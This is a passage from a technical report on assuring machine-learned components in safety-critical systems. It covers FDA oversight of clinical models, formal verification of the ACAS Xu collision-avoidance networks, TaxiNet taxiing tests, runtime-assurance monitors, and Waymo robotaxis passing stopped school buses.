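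The FDA's 2024 version, which the current one replaced, explains the agency's reasoning in detail and covers both manual and automatic updates. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling its device illegally, and the FDA can seize the device. In that version, the FDA also recommends that test data represent the intended patients, including by age, sex and race, and generally come from several sites that did not supply training data. Such a test would probably expose a model that relied on recognising its training hospitals, but not one that relied on detecting chest tubes. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024, however, that the FDA did not require external validation of clinical models.

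A change plan controls the manufacturer's changes to the model, but even an unchanged model could become less accurate if a hospital buys a new scanner or admits different patients. Finding such problems requires monitoring the model in use, and the rules for this monitoring are less complete. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. It had not finalised the guidance by October 2026, when it made doing so a priority for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). In August 2026, the FDA also asked for public comments on how to monitor generative-AI medical devices after they go on sale (FDA, 2026).

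Comparing predictions with outcomes is not enough to monitor a model in use, because the model can change the outcomes. A sepsis alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which the clinical definition then counts as signs of a suspected infection. The alert can therefore look correct partly because of the orders it prompted. Hiding the model's scores from doctors would avoid this, but the four health systems in the 2026 test could not hide both versions' scores for a clean comparison, because they depended on the alerts to care for patients.

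## An aircraft collision-avoidance network checked by proof

Tests on patients or pedestrians always leave some inputs untried. For a small network with few input variables, engineers can sometimes use formal verification to prove how the network behaves across a whole range of inputs. The best-studied case is a set of networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near.

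### From a large table to 45 small networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. ACAS X is a next-generation version, and ACAS Xu is its variant for unmanned aircraft. Its designers modelled encounters between aircraft mathematically and calculated the best advice for each situation in advance, weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. They stored the results in a lookup table.

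*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table's advice in less than 3 megabytes. These networks are an early prototype.

The system uses seven quantities: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. It uses the last two to select one of 45 networks, one for each combination of the nine possible values for the time and five for the previous advice.

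Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and gives a score to each of five options: "clear of conflict", which means carry on, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one 3 degrees. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice. Between inputs and outputs are six layers of 50 switching units. A unit calculates a weighted sum s of the previous layer's values and outputs

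max(0, s)

so it is "on" when s is positive and "off" otherwise.

Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. A fault that affects one encounter in ten million would have an 86% chance of going undetected in that many random tests.

### A proof worked by hand

Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two switching units:

a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, 2x − 1)
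y = a − b

Suppose the output y must always stay below 0.6. To prove this property, a verifier searches for an input that gives y ≥ 0.6. If no such input exists, the property holds.

Each unit is either on or off, which gives four cases. Within each case, the network is an ordinary linear formula.

| a | b | Range of x | Output | Can y reach 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 to 0 | 0 | No |
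| on | off | 0 to 0.5 | x | No, at most 0.5 |
| on | on | 0.5 to 1 | 1 − x | No, at most 0.5 |
| off | on | none (x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5) | – | No |

The property therefore holds for all of the infinitely many values of x. If the requirement were y < 0.4 instead, the second row would contain counterexamples, such as x = 0.45.

Four cases are easy to check, but 300 units give 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The example also suggests a way to save work, because splitting on b alone settles both units. If b is off, x is at most 0.5, so a and y are at most 0.5 too, and it doesn't matter whether a is on. If b is on, x is at least 0.5, so a must be on.

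### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities. It treats the sum entering a unit and the value leaving it as separate variables, and temporarily allows values that violate the unit's activation function. It then corrects these violations one at a time.

In the example, suppose Reluplex is looking for an input with y ≥ 0.4. It might start from x = 0, where y = 0. It raises y to 0.4, which requires a = 0.4. The sum entering that unit is still 0, so Reluplex raises the sum to 0.4, which makes x = 0.4. The sum entering the other unit is then −0.2, so b = 0 and all the values are consistent. Reluplex has found a counterexample without splitting any unit into cases.

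Reluplex splits a unit only after repairing it five times. It also keeps calculating tighter limits on each variable, which often show that a unit must be on or must be off. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units often settled the rest. When a case leads to a contradiction, Reluplex identifies which earlier split caused it and can undo several splits at once.

No such trick is known to work quickly on every network, because the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as a famous logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, each with three statements, and asks whether some choice of true and false makes at least one statement true in every clause. Katz and colleagues showed how to build any such puzzle out of switching units. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the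 expression

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 if at least one of the three statements is true, and 0 if none is. Add up these values for n clauses, and the total reaches n only if the puzzle has a solution. A method that quickly verified every network would therefore also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that. This is a statement about the worst case, and real networks may be much easier.

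### Proved and violated properties

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| 2. Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated in 35 |
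| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved for all |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in other regions | 1 each | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated |

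The violation of property 8 was a real fault in which the network's advice differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had also shown this difference, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Property 2, by contrast, was too strict, because it ruled out behaviour that the developers later judged acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they may continue to favour turning even when the intruder is far away. A property that is too weak would be more dangerous, because an unsafe network could be proved to satisfy it.

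### Faster tools and their mistakes

Most leading tools now begin with a quick estimate, enclosing each unit's bent graph in straight lines and using those lines to calculate a limit on the output. In the two-unit example, treating a and b separately gives y ≤ 1, while the straight lines give y ≤ 0.75. Both limits are correct, but neither proves y < 0.6, so the tool splits a unit into cases and repeats the calculation for each. Graphics processors can work on many of these cases at once.

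An annual competition measures the progress. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 16 regular sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports 13 tools and 24 regular sets.

The ACAS Xu set applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. Three tools solved all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. The property held in 139 problems and failed in 47. Reluplex's proofs of property 1 had taken more than two and a half hours per network on average. PyRAT, one of the three tools, took less than three seconds for each, on newer hardware.

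The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, or 94%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

These tools can have bugs. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times, and α,β-CROWN did so once, on a set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck had no such errors. Rounding is another difficulty, because most proofs treat numbers as exact while computers round them. A manufacturer that relied on a proof would want a separate program to check it, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs in a checkable form.

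Image classifiers remain much harder to verify. The competition included a network trained to make proofs easier, tested on CIFAR-10 pictures with changes of up to 8/255. It classified 57.19% of unaltered pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved its answer both right and stable for 35.49%. Better attacks could lower the RobustBench record of 73.71%, but not the proved figure, as long as the proofs are sound.

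### From one decision to a whole encounter

All ten properties concern a single piece of advice. In flight, the aircraft turns, the geometry changes, and a second later the system gives new advice based on the new positions and its own previous answer. If sₜ is the state of both aircraft at second t, N the network's advice and F the laws of motion, then

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, N(sₜ))

Property 3 guarantees that the aircraft won't stay on course when an intruder is straight ahead, but not that the turn will be sharp enough or that the next piece of advice won't reverse it.

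Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters by working backwards from every near-collision, defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance and no vertical separation. For each of the five possible pieces of advice, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They then ran the network on those earlier states and kept only the ones in which it would have given that advice. They repeated this until no states were left or until they reached a state in which the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where an encounter begins. If they reached such a state, they had found a complete path from a safe distance to a near-collision.

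To keep the number of states finite, Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid, so they only had to run the network on each grid value. This works for a network of any size, but only if it has few inputs. Strictly, the result applies only to a system that rounds its inputs in the same way.

The researchers assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed advice instantly, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. Even under these favorable assumptions, they could not prove the system safe. They made the grid finer until they found encounters in which the original networks, without any rounding, also allowed a collision. With stricter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they could prove the rounded system safe.

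The earlier proofs, by contrast, had shown that the same family of networks satisfied most of the properties people had thought to write down. But the event that matters is a collision, which can result from a series of turns that are each reasonable on their own.

For some simpler control systems, engineers can prove safety over any length of time without tracing every path. They look for a set of safe states that no step of the system leads out of. A system that starts inside the set then stays safe indefinitely. One group of problems in the 2026 competition contained 12 of this kind, for systems described by two to six numbers. The best tools solved all 12, and the proposed safe set was valid in half of them.

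### No formula for a pedestrian

A proof needs a property stated in mathematical terms. This is simple for ACAS Xu because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. For example, "the intruder is far away" can be written as ρ ≥ r, where ρ is the distance to the intruder and r is a threshold that an engineer chooses.

For a pedestrian detector f, the natural property would be

for all x in S, f(x) = "pedestrian"

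where S is the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. The verification tool needs S as a set of conditions on pixel values, and nobody can supply them. If somebody could, the conditions would themselves be a perfect pedestrian detector, and there would be no need to train a network.

Researchers therefore verify a substitute, usually robustness to small pixel changes in a labelled photograph. One set in the competition tests this on a small object detector, which must keep at least one correct box around an object in a 52 × 52 pixel image. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases. Another set covers classifiers for German road signs. No tool proved any of its 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

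Such a proof covers only small pixel changes to one photograph. If a pedestrian wore a different coat or stood one step further to the left, the picture would usually fall far outside that range. Another set of problems uses camera movement instead of arbitrary pixel changes, which is closer to what a robot experiences, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

A more ambitious substitute defines the set with a second network trained to generate altered images. In one example, the generator slants handwritten digits, and the tool must determine whether a classifier reads every generated version correctly. Several tools solved all 72 problems, and the property held in 64 of them. A proof covers every image the generator can produce within the stated range. Testing is again needed to establish whether those images match what a camera would capture.

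### Guarantees when conditions change

If engineers can't describe every pedestrian, they might settle for a guarantee about the average error in new conditions. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, give a formula for this. Let R_P(f) be the average loss of a model f under the training conditions and R_Q(f) its average loss under the new ones, with the loss on each input between 0 and 1. Then

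R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ρ · L_ℓ · L_f

Here ρ is an upper bound on the size of the shift, measured as the average distance one would have to move the training inputs to turn them into the new ones. L_f bounds how fast the model's output can change as its input changes, and verification tools can calculate such a bound. L_ℓ bounds how fast the loss can change as the output changes.

The guarantee holds only if the shift is no larger than ρ, so someone has to choose that limit or estimate it from data gathered in the new conditions. The shift must also be a pure covariate shift. If the new hospital records pneumonia by different rules, the guarantee fails, and the problem would not show up in the hospital's unlabelled images.

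The formula holds only if the right answer also changes smoothly with the input, an assumption that Gokavarapu and colleagues do not state. Suppose a model answers "healthy" for every value of a measurement x, but only patients with x below 0.5 are healthy. In training, 99% of patients have x = 0.49 and 1% have x = 0.51. At the new hospital, the shares are reversed. The shift is only about 0.02, and L_f = 0 because the model's output never changes, so the formula allows no increase in error. But the error rate rises from 1% to 99%. Adding a term for how quickly the probability of each diagnosis changes with x would repair the formula, but nobody knows how large that term is for real images.

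Even if all the assumptions hold, the limit may be too loose to be useful. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it a distance of about 1.74. For an ordinary classifier, a change of that size can raise the loss from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so L_ℓ · L_f must be at least about 1/1.74. If a shift moves pictures by 1.74 or more on average, the formula allows an error rate of 100%. Fog changes most pixels by much more than 8/255. The formula is more promising for components with a few physical inputs and a smooth response, which are also the ones existing tools verify best.

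### Aviation rules still in draft

Aviation authorities must decide what evidence to accept for components that engineers can only partly specify. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International, reviewed whether the existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems are compatible with machine learning, and outlined what a new standard would need. SAE is writing that standard with its European counterpart, EUROCAE, through a joint committee set up in 2019.

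The new standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, covers how to develop and assure aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation from that August, gave the committee's target for publication as June 2026. By early December 2026, there appeared to be no announcement of its publication.

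The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is preparing the regulations, and on 10 November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents it as a response to the EU's AI Act and as a framework that could later extend to other areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to the rules for each area. EASA's September 2026 list of recent work does not include that proposal, but it does include a new draft, dated 3 June 2026, of the agency's technical guidance, Proposed Issue 03 of its AI Concept Paper.

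EASA (2026) wrote the paper containing that list for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. In it, the agency acknowledges that requirements may not fully describe how a learned component behaves. It therefore wants evidence about the data, the training process and the finished model, including evidence that the model is robust and works on new inputs within its declared operating domain. The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. EASA distinguishes four levels, from software that only processes information (level 0) to operations with little or no human intervention (level 3). A network that advises a remote pilot seems to belong at level 1, and one that turns the aircraft itself under human oversight at level 2.

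Parts of the SAE and EUROCAE work will take longer. EUROCAE's work programme lists June 2027 as the target for two documents, one with supporting information on ED-324 and one on the standard's gaps for systems that learn by trial and error.

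## A taxiing aircraft network guarded by monitors

Formal verification helps much less with a network that processes camera images than with the collision-avoidance networks. Engineers can instead monitor such a network while it runs and take control away from it when something goes wrong. Researchers have tried this with an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft on the ground.

### How TaxiNet steers

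The system's network, TaxiNet, receives pictures from a forward-facing camera on the right wing. It uses each picture to estimate the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the runway centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and that line. A conventional, handwritten controller converts the two estimates into a steering command. The aircraft moves, the camera takes another picture and the cycle repeats. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that the network has 24 layers.

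Boeing developed the system for a research programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The aircraft had to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline at all times.

### Four thousand simulated runs

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested this requirement in the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing gave the university researchers on the team the network but did not tell them which images it was trained on, so they did not know in advance where the gaps in the training data were.

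For each run, a program chose six values at random: the aircraft's position across and along the runway, its heading, the time between 6 am and 6 pm, one of six cloud types and the amount of rain. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. To allow for this, Fremont and colleagues relaxed the requirement. The aircraft had ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line and then had to stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds. They scored each run by

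ρ = max over s ≤ 10 of [ min over t ≥ s of (1.5 − |e(t)|) ]

where e(t) is the cross-track error in metres at second t. A positive ρ means that the run met the requirement, and the size of ρ shows by how much it passed or failed.

In over 4,000 runs, TaxiNet met the requirement 55.2% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%. These whole-system rates do not estimate how often it would fail in ordinary use, because few aircraft start taxiing 8 metres off the line.

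Plotting ρ against each of the six values revealed three main problems. The system consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along it, where ρ was around −30. The airport map showed that another runway crosses there, and the crossing hides the centreline and edge markings.

The third problem, poor performance between 2 and 3 pm on cloudless days, was harder to explain, since the picture was bright and the system did very well at noon. Dark clouds worsened performance at 8 am but improved it at 2 pm. The researchers compared pictures from different times and noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the frame shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they repeated the cloudless runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

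An engineer could have guessed that dim light would cause trouble, but the shadow is a less obvious cause. The researchers had also suspected tyre marks on the runway, but these had a negligible effect. To find out which part of the system was at fault, they reran the failed cases with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so all the failures came from the network and not the controller.

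### What retraining repaired

Fremont and colleagues trained new versions of the network on images drawn from the varied conditions of their tests, using the same number of images as for the original.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Conditions chosen at random | 82% | 3.9% |
| Conditions spread evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
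| Extra images of the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. The version with extra images rarely left the runway at the crossing, but it still strayed several metres from the line there, and it did worse than the other retrained versions along the rest of the runway. Because the total number of images was fixed, the extra ones displaced others, and the stretch from 400 to 1,200 metres supplied 10% of the images instead of 40%.

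Adding images without removing any did not always help either. The researchers trained the second network in the table further, with 20% more images. The share of runs in which it met the requirement rose from 82% to 85% when the added images showed varied conditions, but fell to 73% when they showed only the crossing.

The same program generated the retrained networks' training images and test images, so some of the improvement may come from a closer match between them. A real runway would bring a new distribution shift. Fremont and colleagues call the remaining 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system and point out that TaxiNet is a prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

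### Handing control to a fallback

Runtime assurance accepts that the network will sometimes be wrong. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, trace the idea to Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, which has four parts:

1. A high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified. Here it includes the learned component.
2. A monitor that checks the state of the system or the controller's proposed action.
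3. A simpler fallback controller that engineers can verify, for example one that brakes to a stop.
4. A switching rule that decides which controller is in charge.

The switching rule has to act while the fallback can still prevent an accident. Suppose an aircraft is a distance y from the centreline and heading away from it at an angle θ. Its speed is v, its brakes slow it at a rate a, and they take a time τ to respond. Its stopping distance is

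d = vτ + v²/(2a)

While it stops, it drifts a further d · sin θ sideways. If the edge of the runway is a distance w from the centreline and the monitor's estimate of y may be wrong by up to m, the fallback must take over while

|y| + d · sin θ + m < w

At 10 metres per second, with a = 2 m/s², τ = 0.5 s and θ = 10°, the aircraft needs 30 metres to stop and drifts 5.2 metres sideways. If the monitor acted only when the aircraft reached the edge, the aircraft would stop 5.2 metres beyond it. At half the speed, the drift is 1.5 metres.

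More generally, engineers look for a safe set of states within which the fallback can always keep the system, similar to the sets in the proofs for simple control systems. The switching rule accepts the learned controller's action only if the next state will also be in the set. The proof concerns only the set, the check and the fallback, so it works for a network of any size.

### Monitors on Boeing's taxiing system

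*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how a team led by Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, built such a guard around Boeing's taxiing system. Aircraft software standards require evidence that a program does nothing beyond its requirements. Nobody can give that evidence for a network, so the team tried to ensure that no unexpected output could endanger the aircraft.

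Three monitors estimate the cross-track error without using the network. The preferred one adds up velocity readings from GPS. Small errors accumulate in this sum, so a second monitor periodically corrects it. The second monitor finds the centreline in camera images with conventional edge and pattern detection, and it takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate. If neither works, a third calculates the aircraft's movement from its acceleration, starting from the last good estimate. A selector chooses the monitor with the highest confidence at each moment.

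A contingency manager then predicts where the aircraft would stop and issues a NORMAL, SLOW or HALT command. SLOW shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that the programs match the specifications.

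To test the monitors, the team deliberately trained networks badly. They trained one only on morning images and had it steer at 4 pm, and trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. Both times, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer reports no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the design can work but not how often it would fail. They also covered only faults that the team had chosen.

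The system uses a network even though GPS can locate the aircraft, because control and monitoring need different precision. The controller has to hold the aircraft within 1.5 metres of a line, while the monitor only has to determine whether the aircraft will stay on a much wider runway.

The design follows ASTM F3269, an industry standard for keeping unmanned aircraft with complex software within safe limits. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the thinking behind the standard's second revision in *ASTM F3269*. According to Cofer, one aim is to persuade the US aviation regulator that good monitors would let a manufacturer change a learned component without recertifying the whole aircraft. Correcting a network by retraining would then be much easier, because the evidence for the guard would remain valid.

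Tests on real aircraft have continued with people as the monitors. Boeing (2025) taxied a single-engine Cessna at a NASA site in California with the pilots largely hands-off, and says that pilots using the system would watch it constantly, as they do an autopilot. Boeing also demonstrated machine-learning taxi and runway-safety systems with EASA to work out what a regulator should require (Warwick, *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*). Airbus has since finished a three-year project on AI-assisted ground operations with 500 hours on the tarmac (Comoglio, 2026, *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign*). In October 2026, Reliable Robotics said that its modified Cessna had taxied, taken off and landed autonomously (Daleo, 2026, *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*).

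### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A fourth monitor in Collins Aerospace's design checks whether the network's input resembles its training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews dozens of detection methods, many of which rely on one of three measurements.

Some detectors measure distance inside the network. Each picture produces a list of numbers z in one of the network's later layers. If μ is the average list for the training pictures and Σ is the matrix that describes how the numbers vary together, the distance D is given by

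D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

This formula, the Mahalanobis distance, measures each difference relative to the usual variation. If one number usually varies by 1 and another by 0.1, a change of 0.5 is normal for the first but large for the second.

Other detectors measure reconstruction error. Developers train a second network, an autoencoder, to compress a picture x into a short code and rebuild it as x̂. The autoencoder is trained only on familiar pictures, so the error ‖x − x̂‖² should be large for unfamiliar ones.

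A third approach is to train several networks from different random starting points and compare their estimates. If five versions of TaxiNet all estimate that the aircraft is between 0.4 and 0.6 metres from the centreline, the image is probably similar to those they were trained on. If their estimates range from 3 metres left to 2 metres right, at least some of them are wrong.

All three methods work best on inputs that differ greatly from the training data. An unfamiliar object with the same texture or shape as a familiar one may produce similar numbers inside the network. Reconstruction error is less accurate near the boundary of the training data. Networks trained on the same data can also agree on the same wrong answer. Hodge and colleagues consider comparisons between networks adequate for testing and for less critical systems, but not for most safety-critical systems in operation. Complex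 detectors may also respond too slowly, and few of the reviewed papers give running times, let alone worst-case ones.

No detector is best in every setting. The review cites a comparison of five scores in which one of the simplest, the network's highest class probability, performed best overall, though not on every dataset.

A network can also make errors on familiar inputs. Hodge and colleagues distinguish three gaps, using a European car's sign recogniser as an example. A Chinese road sign lies outside the car's operating domain. A rare European sign lies inside the domain but appears in few training images. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that was in its training data. A detector that measures only familiarity would probably not flag that last sign, or the runway crossing where the retrained TaxiNet strayed by several metres despite having trained on many images of it.

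A detector can also make the opposite error. The review describes a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling makes no difference to the task, but a general detector may treat every picture of it as unfamiliar and stop a robot that would have driven safely. An ideal detector would ignore features that do not matter for the task, but designing one requires knowing which features those are.

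### The cost of false alarms

A monitor makes many decisions, so even a low error rate can produce frequent alarms. A camera taking 10 pictures a second produces 600 a minute. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of ordinary pictures, it raises six false alarms a minute.

Most alarms will then be false, as most sepsis alerts were. If one picture in 10,000 is dangerous and the detector catches 99% of those, only about 1% of its alarms are real. An aircraft that braked at every alarm would make little progress. Hodge and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms slow a system down and make operators distrust it.

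The usual remedy is to act only when an alarm persists. If errors in successive pictures are independent, three false alarms in a row have a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million. At 36,000 pictures an hour, that is about one false stop every 28 hours.

Persistence costs reaction time, especially if the detector is weak. If it flags each dangerous picture with probability q, the average number of pictures before it has flagged k in a row is

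(1 − qᵏ) / [(1 − q) qᵏ]

With k = 3, this is 3.7 pictures for q = 0.9 but 14 pictures for q = 0.5. Fourteen pictures take 1.4 seconds, during which an aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second covers 14 metres. The switching rule has to include this delay in τ, so the fallback must take over earlier, sometimes when it is not needed.

The 28-hour figure also assumes that false alarms are independent from one picture to the next, which is unlikely because a shadow or a patch of wet tarmac stays in view for many pictures. If the same 1% of false alarms came in streaks of ten, there would be a streak every 100 seconds, and each would pass the three-in-a-row test. Filtering them out would require waiting more than a second.

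Developers can limit the harm a noisy detector does by giving it a smaller role. In Cofer's design, the monitors that estimate position determine when the aircraft slows down or stops, and the familiarity check helps determine when it may resume. A false alarm from the familiarity check should therefore prolong a stop more often than cause one.

### A fallback that works with the network

Even a monitor that never misses a hazard can make a vehicle useless if the fallback always stops it. Bansal and colleagues worked on this problem for cars. They started from an earlier design in which a conventional program looks for obstacles in lidar data. The program does not identify objects, but geometry guarantees that it will find any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least

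kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. With k = 0.02 and b = 0.3 metres, for example, it would be certain to find a child 1.1 metres tall from 40 metres away. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² after half a second could stop in that distance from about 64 km/h, so the guarantee would hold up to that speed.

The earlier design brakes to a stop for any nearby obstacle that the network has failed to detect, including one in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues added two-way communication between the safety program and the network. The safety program can send the obstacle's position to the network's planner and request a new plan, which it checks before use. If the new plan is also unsafe, the car brakes. The safety program also receives the network's estimate of the lane boundaries, so it brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane but only releases the accelerator for one in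 an adjacent lane.

The researchers tested the lane information in a driving simulator, with ten runs per case. They made the network miss a parked obstacle by replaying the actions it had taken on an empty road.

| System | Obstacle in the lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle beside the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Earlier design | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
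| With lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

They tested replanning in a different simulator because the network in the first could not accept new constraints. The car completed 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in its lane. No system has yet used both forms of communication.

Safety standards normally forbid a verified program from relying on an unverified one. Bansal and colleagues argue that an exception is safe if the borrowed information does not depend on the function that the program guards, as lane detection does not depend on obstacle detection. They also show what happens if both fail together. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane error leads to a dangerous decision, f₂ the same for a missed obstacle, and f₃ the chance that a lane error spoils the safety program's result. The risk is then

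- f₁ with the earlier design
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with lane information
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with the network alone

If f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, these risks are 20%, 56% and 92%. Bansal and colleagues exclude double failures from the guarantee. But one network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so low sun or heavy rain could plausibly cause both errors at once.

The guarantee also assumes that obstacles stand still and sensors work correctly. A laser that erased an obstacle from the lidar data would defeat both the safety program and the network.

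### Learned monitors and unsafe stops

Runtime assurance is most convincing when the monitor and the fallback are simpler than the component they guard. Cofer asks whether engineers can always achieve this. They can for taxiing, because position is easy to measure in other ways. The lidar program can detect an object in the road, but recognising that a person on the pavement is about to step into the road probably requires another learned component. A familiarity detector is often a neural network too, with its own training data and gaps.

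A learned monitor may still be useful if it fails on different inputs from the network it guards, but engineers then need evidence that it does, and the proof no longer covers the whole guard. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping large language and vision models out of direct control. The models would help build an explicit description of the scene, with an "unknown" status where the evidence is poor. A monitor and a verified fallback would work from explicit rules.

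The fallback can also be dangerous. A car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind, and an aircraft that halts on a runway may be in the path of another that is landing. Some operators can have staff help a vehicle remotely, but only after it has stopped. Hodge and colleagues describe newer systems that use large models to choose or create a fallback for the situation. One of them, FORTRESS, accepts a new plan if the plan stays far enough from known kinds of failure, which offers little protection against kinds nobody has recorded.

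For the next phase of the DARPA programme, Cofer's team turned to collision avoidance in flight, where the monitor switches control to a conventional avoidance program. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so this program has to steer it past the intruder. Engineers must therefore show that the manoeuvre is safe from every position in which the monitor might activate the program.

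## Robotaxis that kept passing stopped school buses

A fallback that stops the vehicle can be dangerous on a motorway, but the law requires drivers to stop and wait when an American school bus flashes its red lights and swings out a stop sign. In autumn 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, began to pass such buses while children were getting on or off. Waymo identified a cause and updated every affected car by mid-November, but its cars kept passing stopped buses.

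### An update that made cars drive on

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. A media report prompted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

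Waymo gave its explanation in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers fill in to recall a vehicle. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, but none had to go to a garage, because Waymo had already installed new software.

Waymo's cars already had features to stop them from blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. On 20 August, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do, and by mid-September it was running on much of the fleet. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to clear the way.

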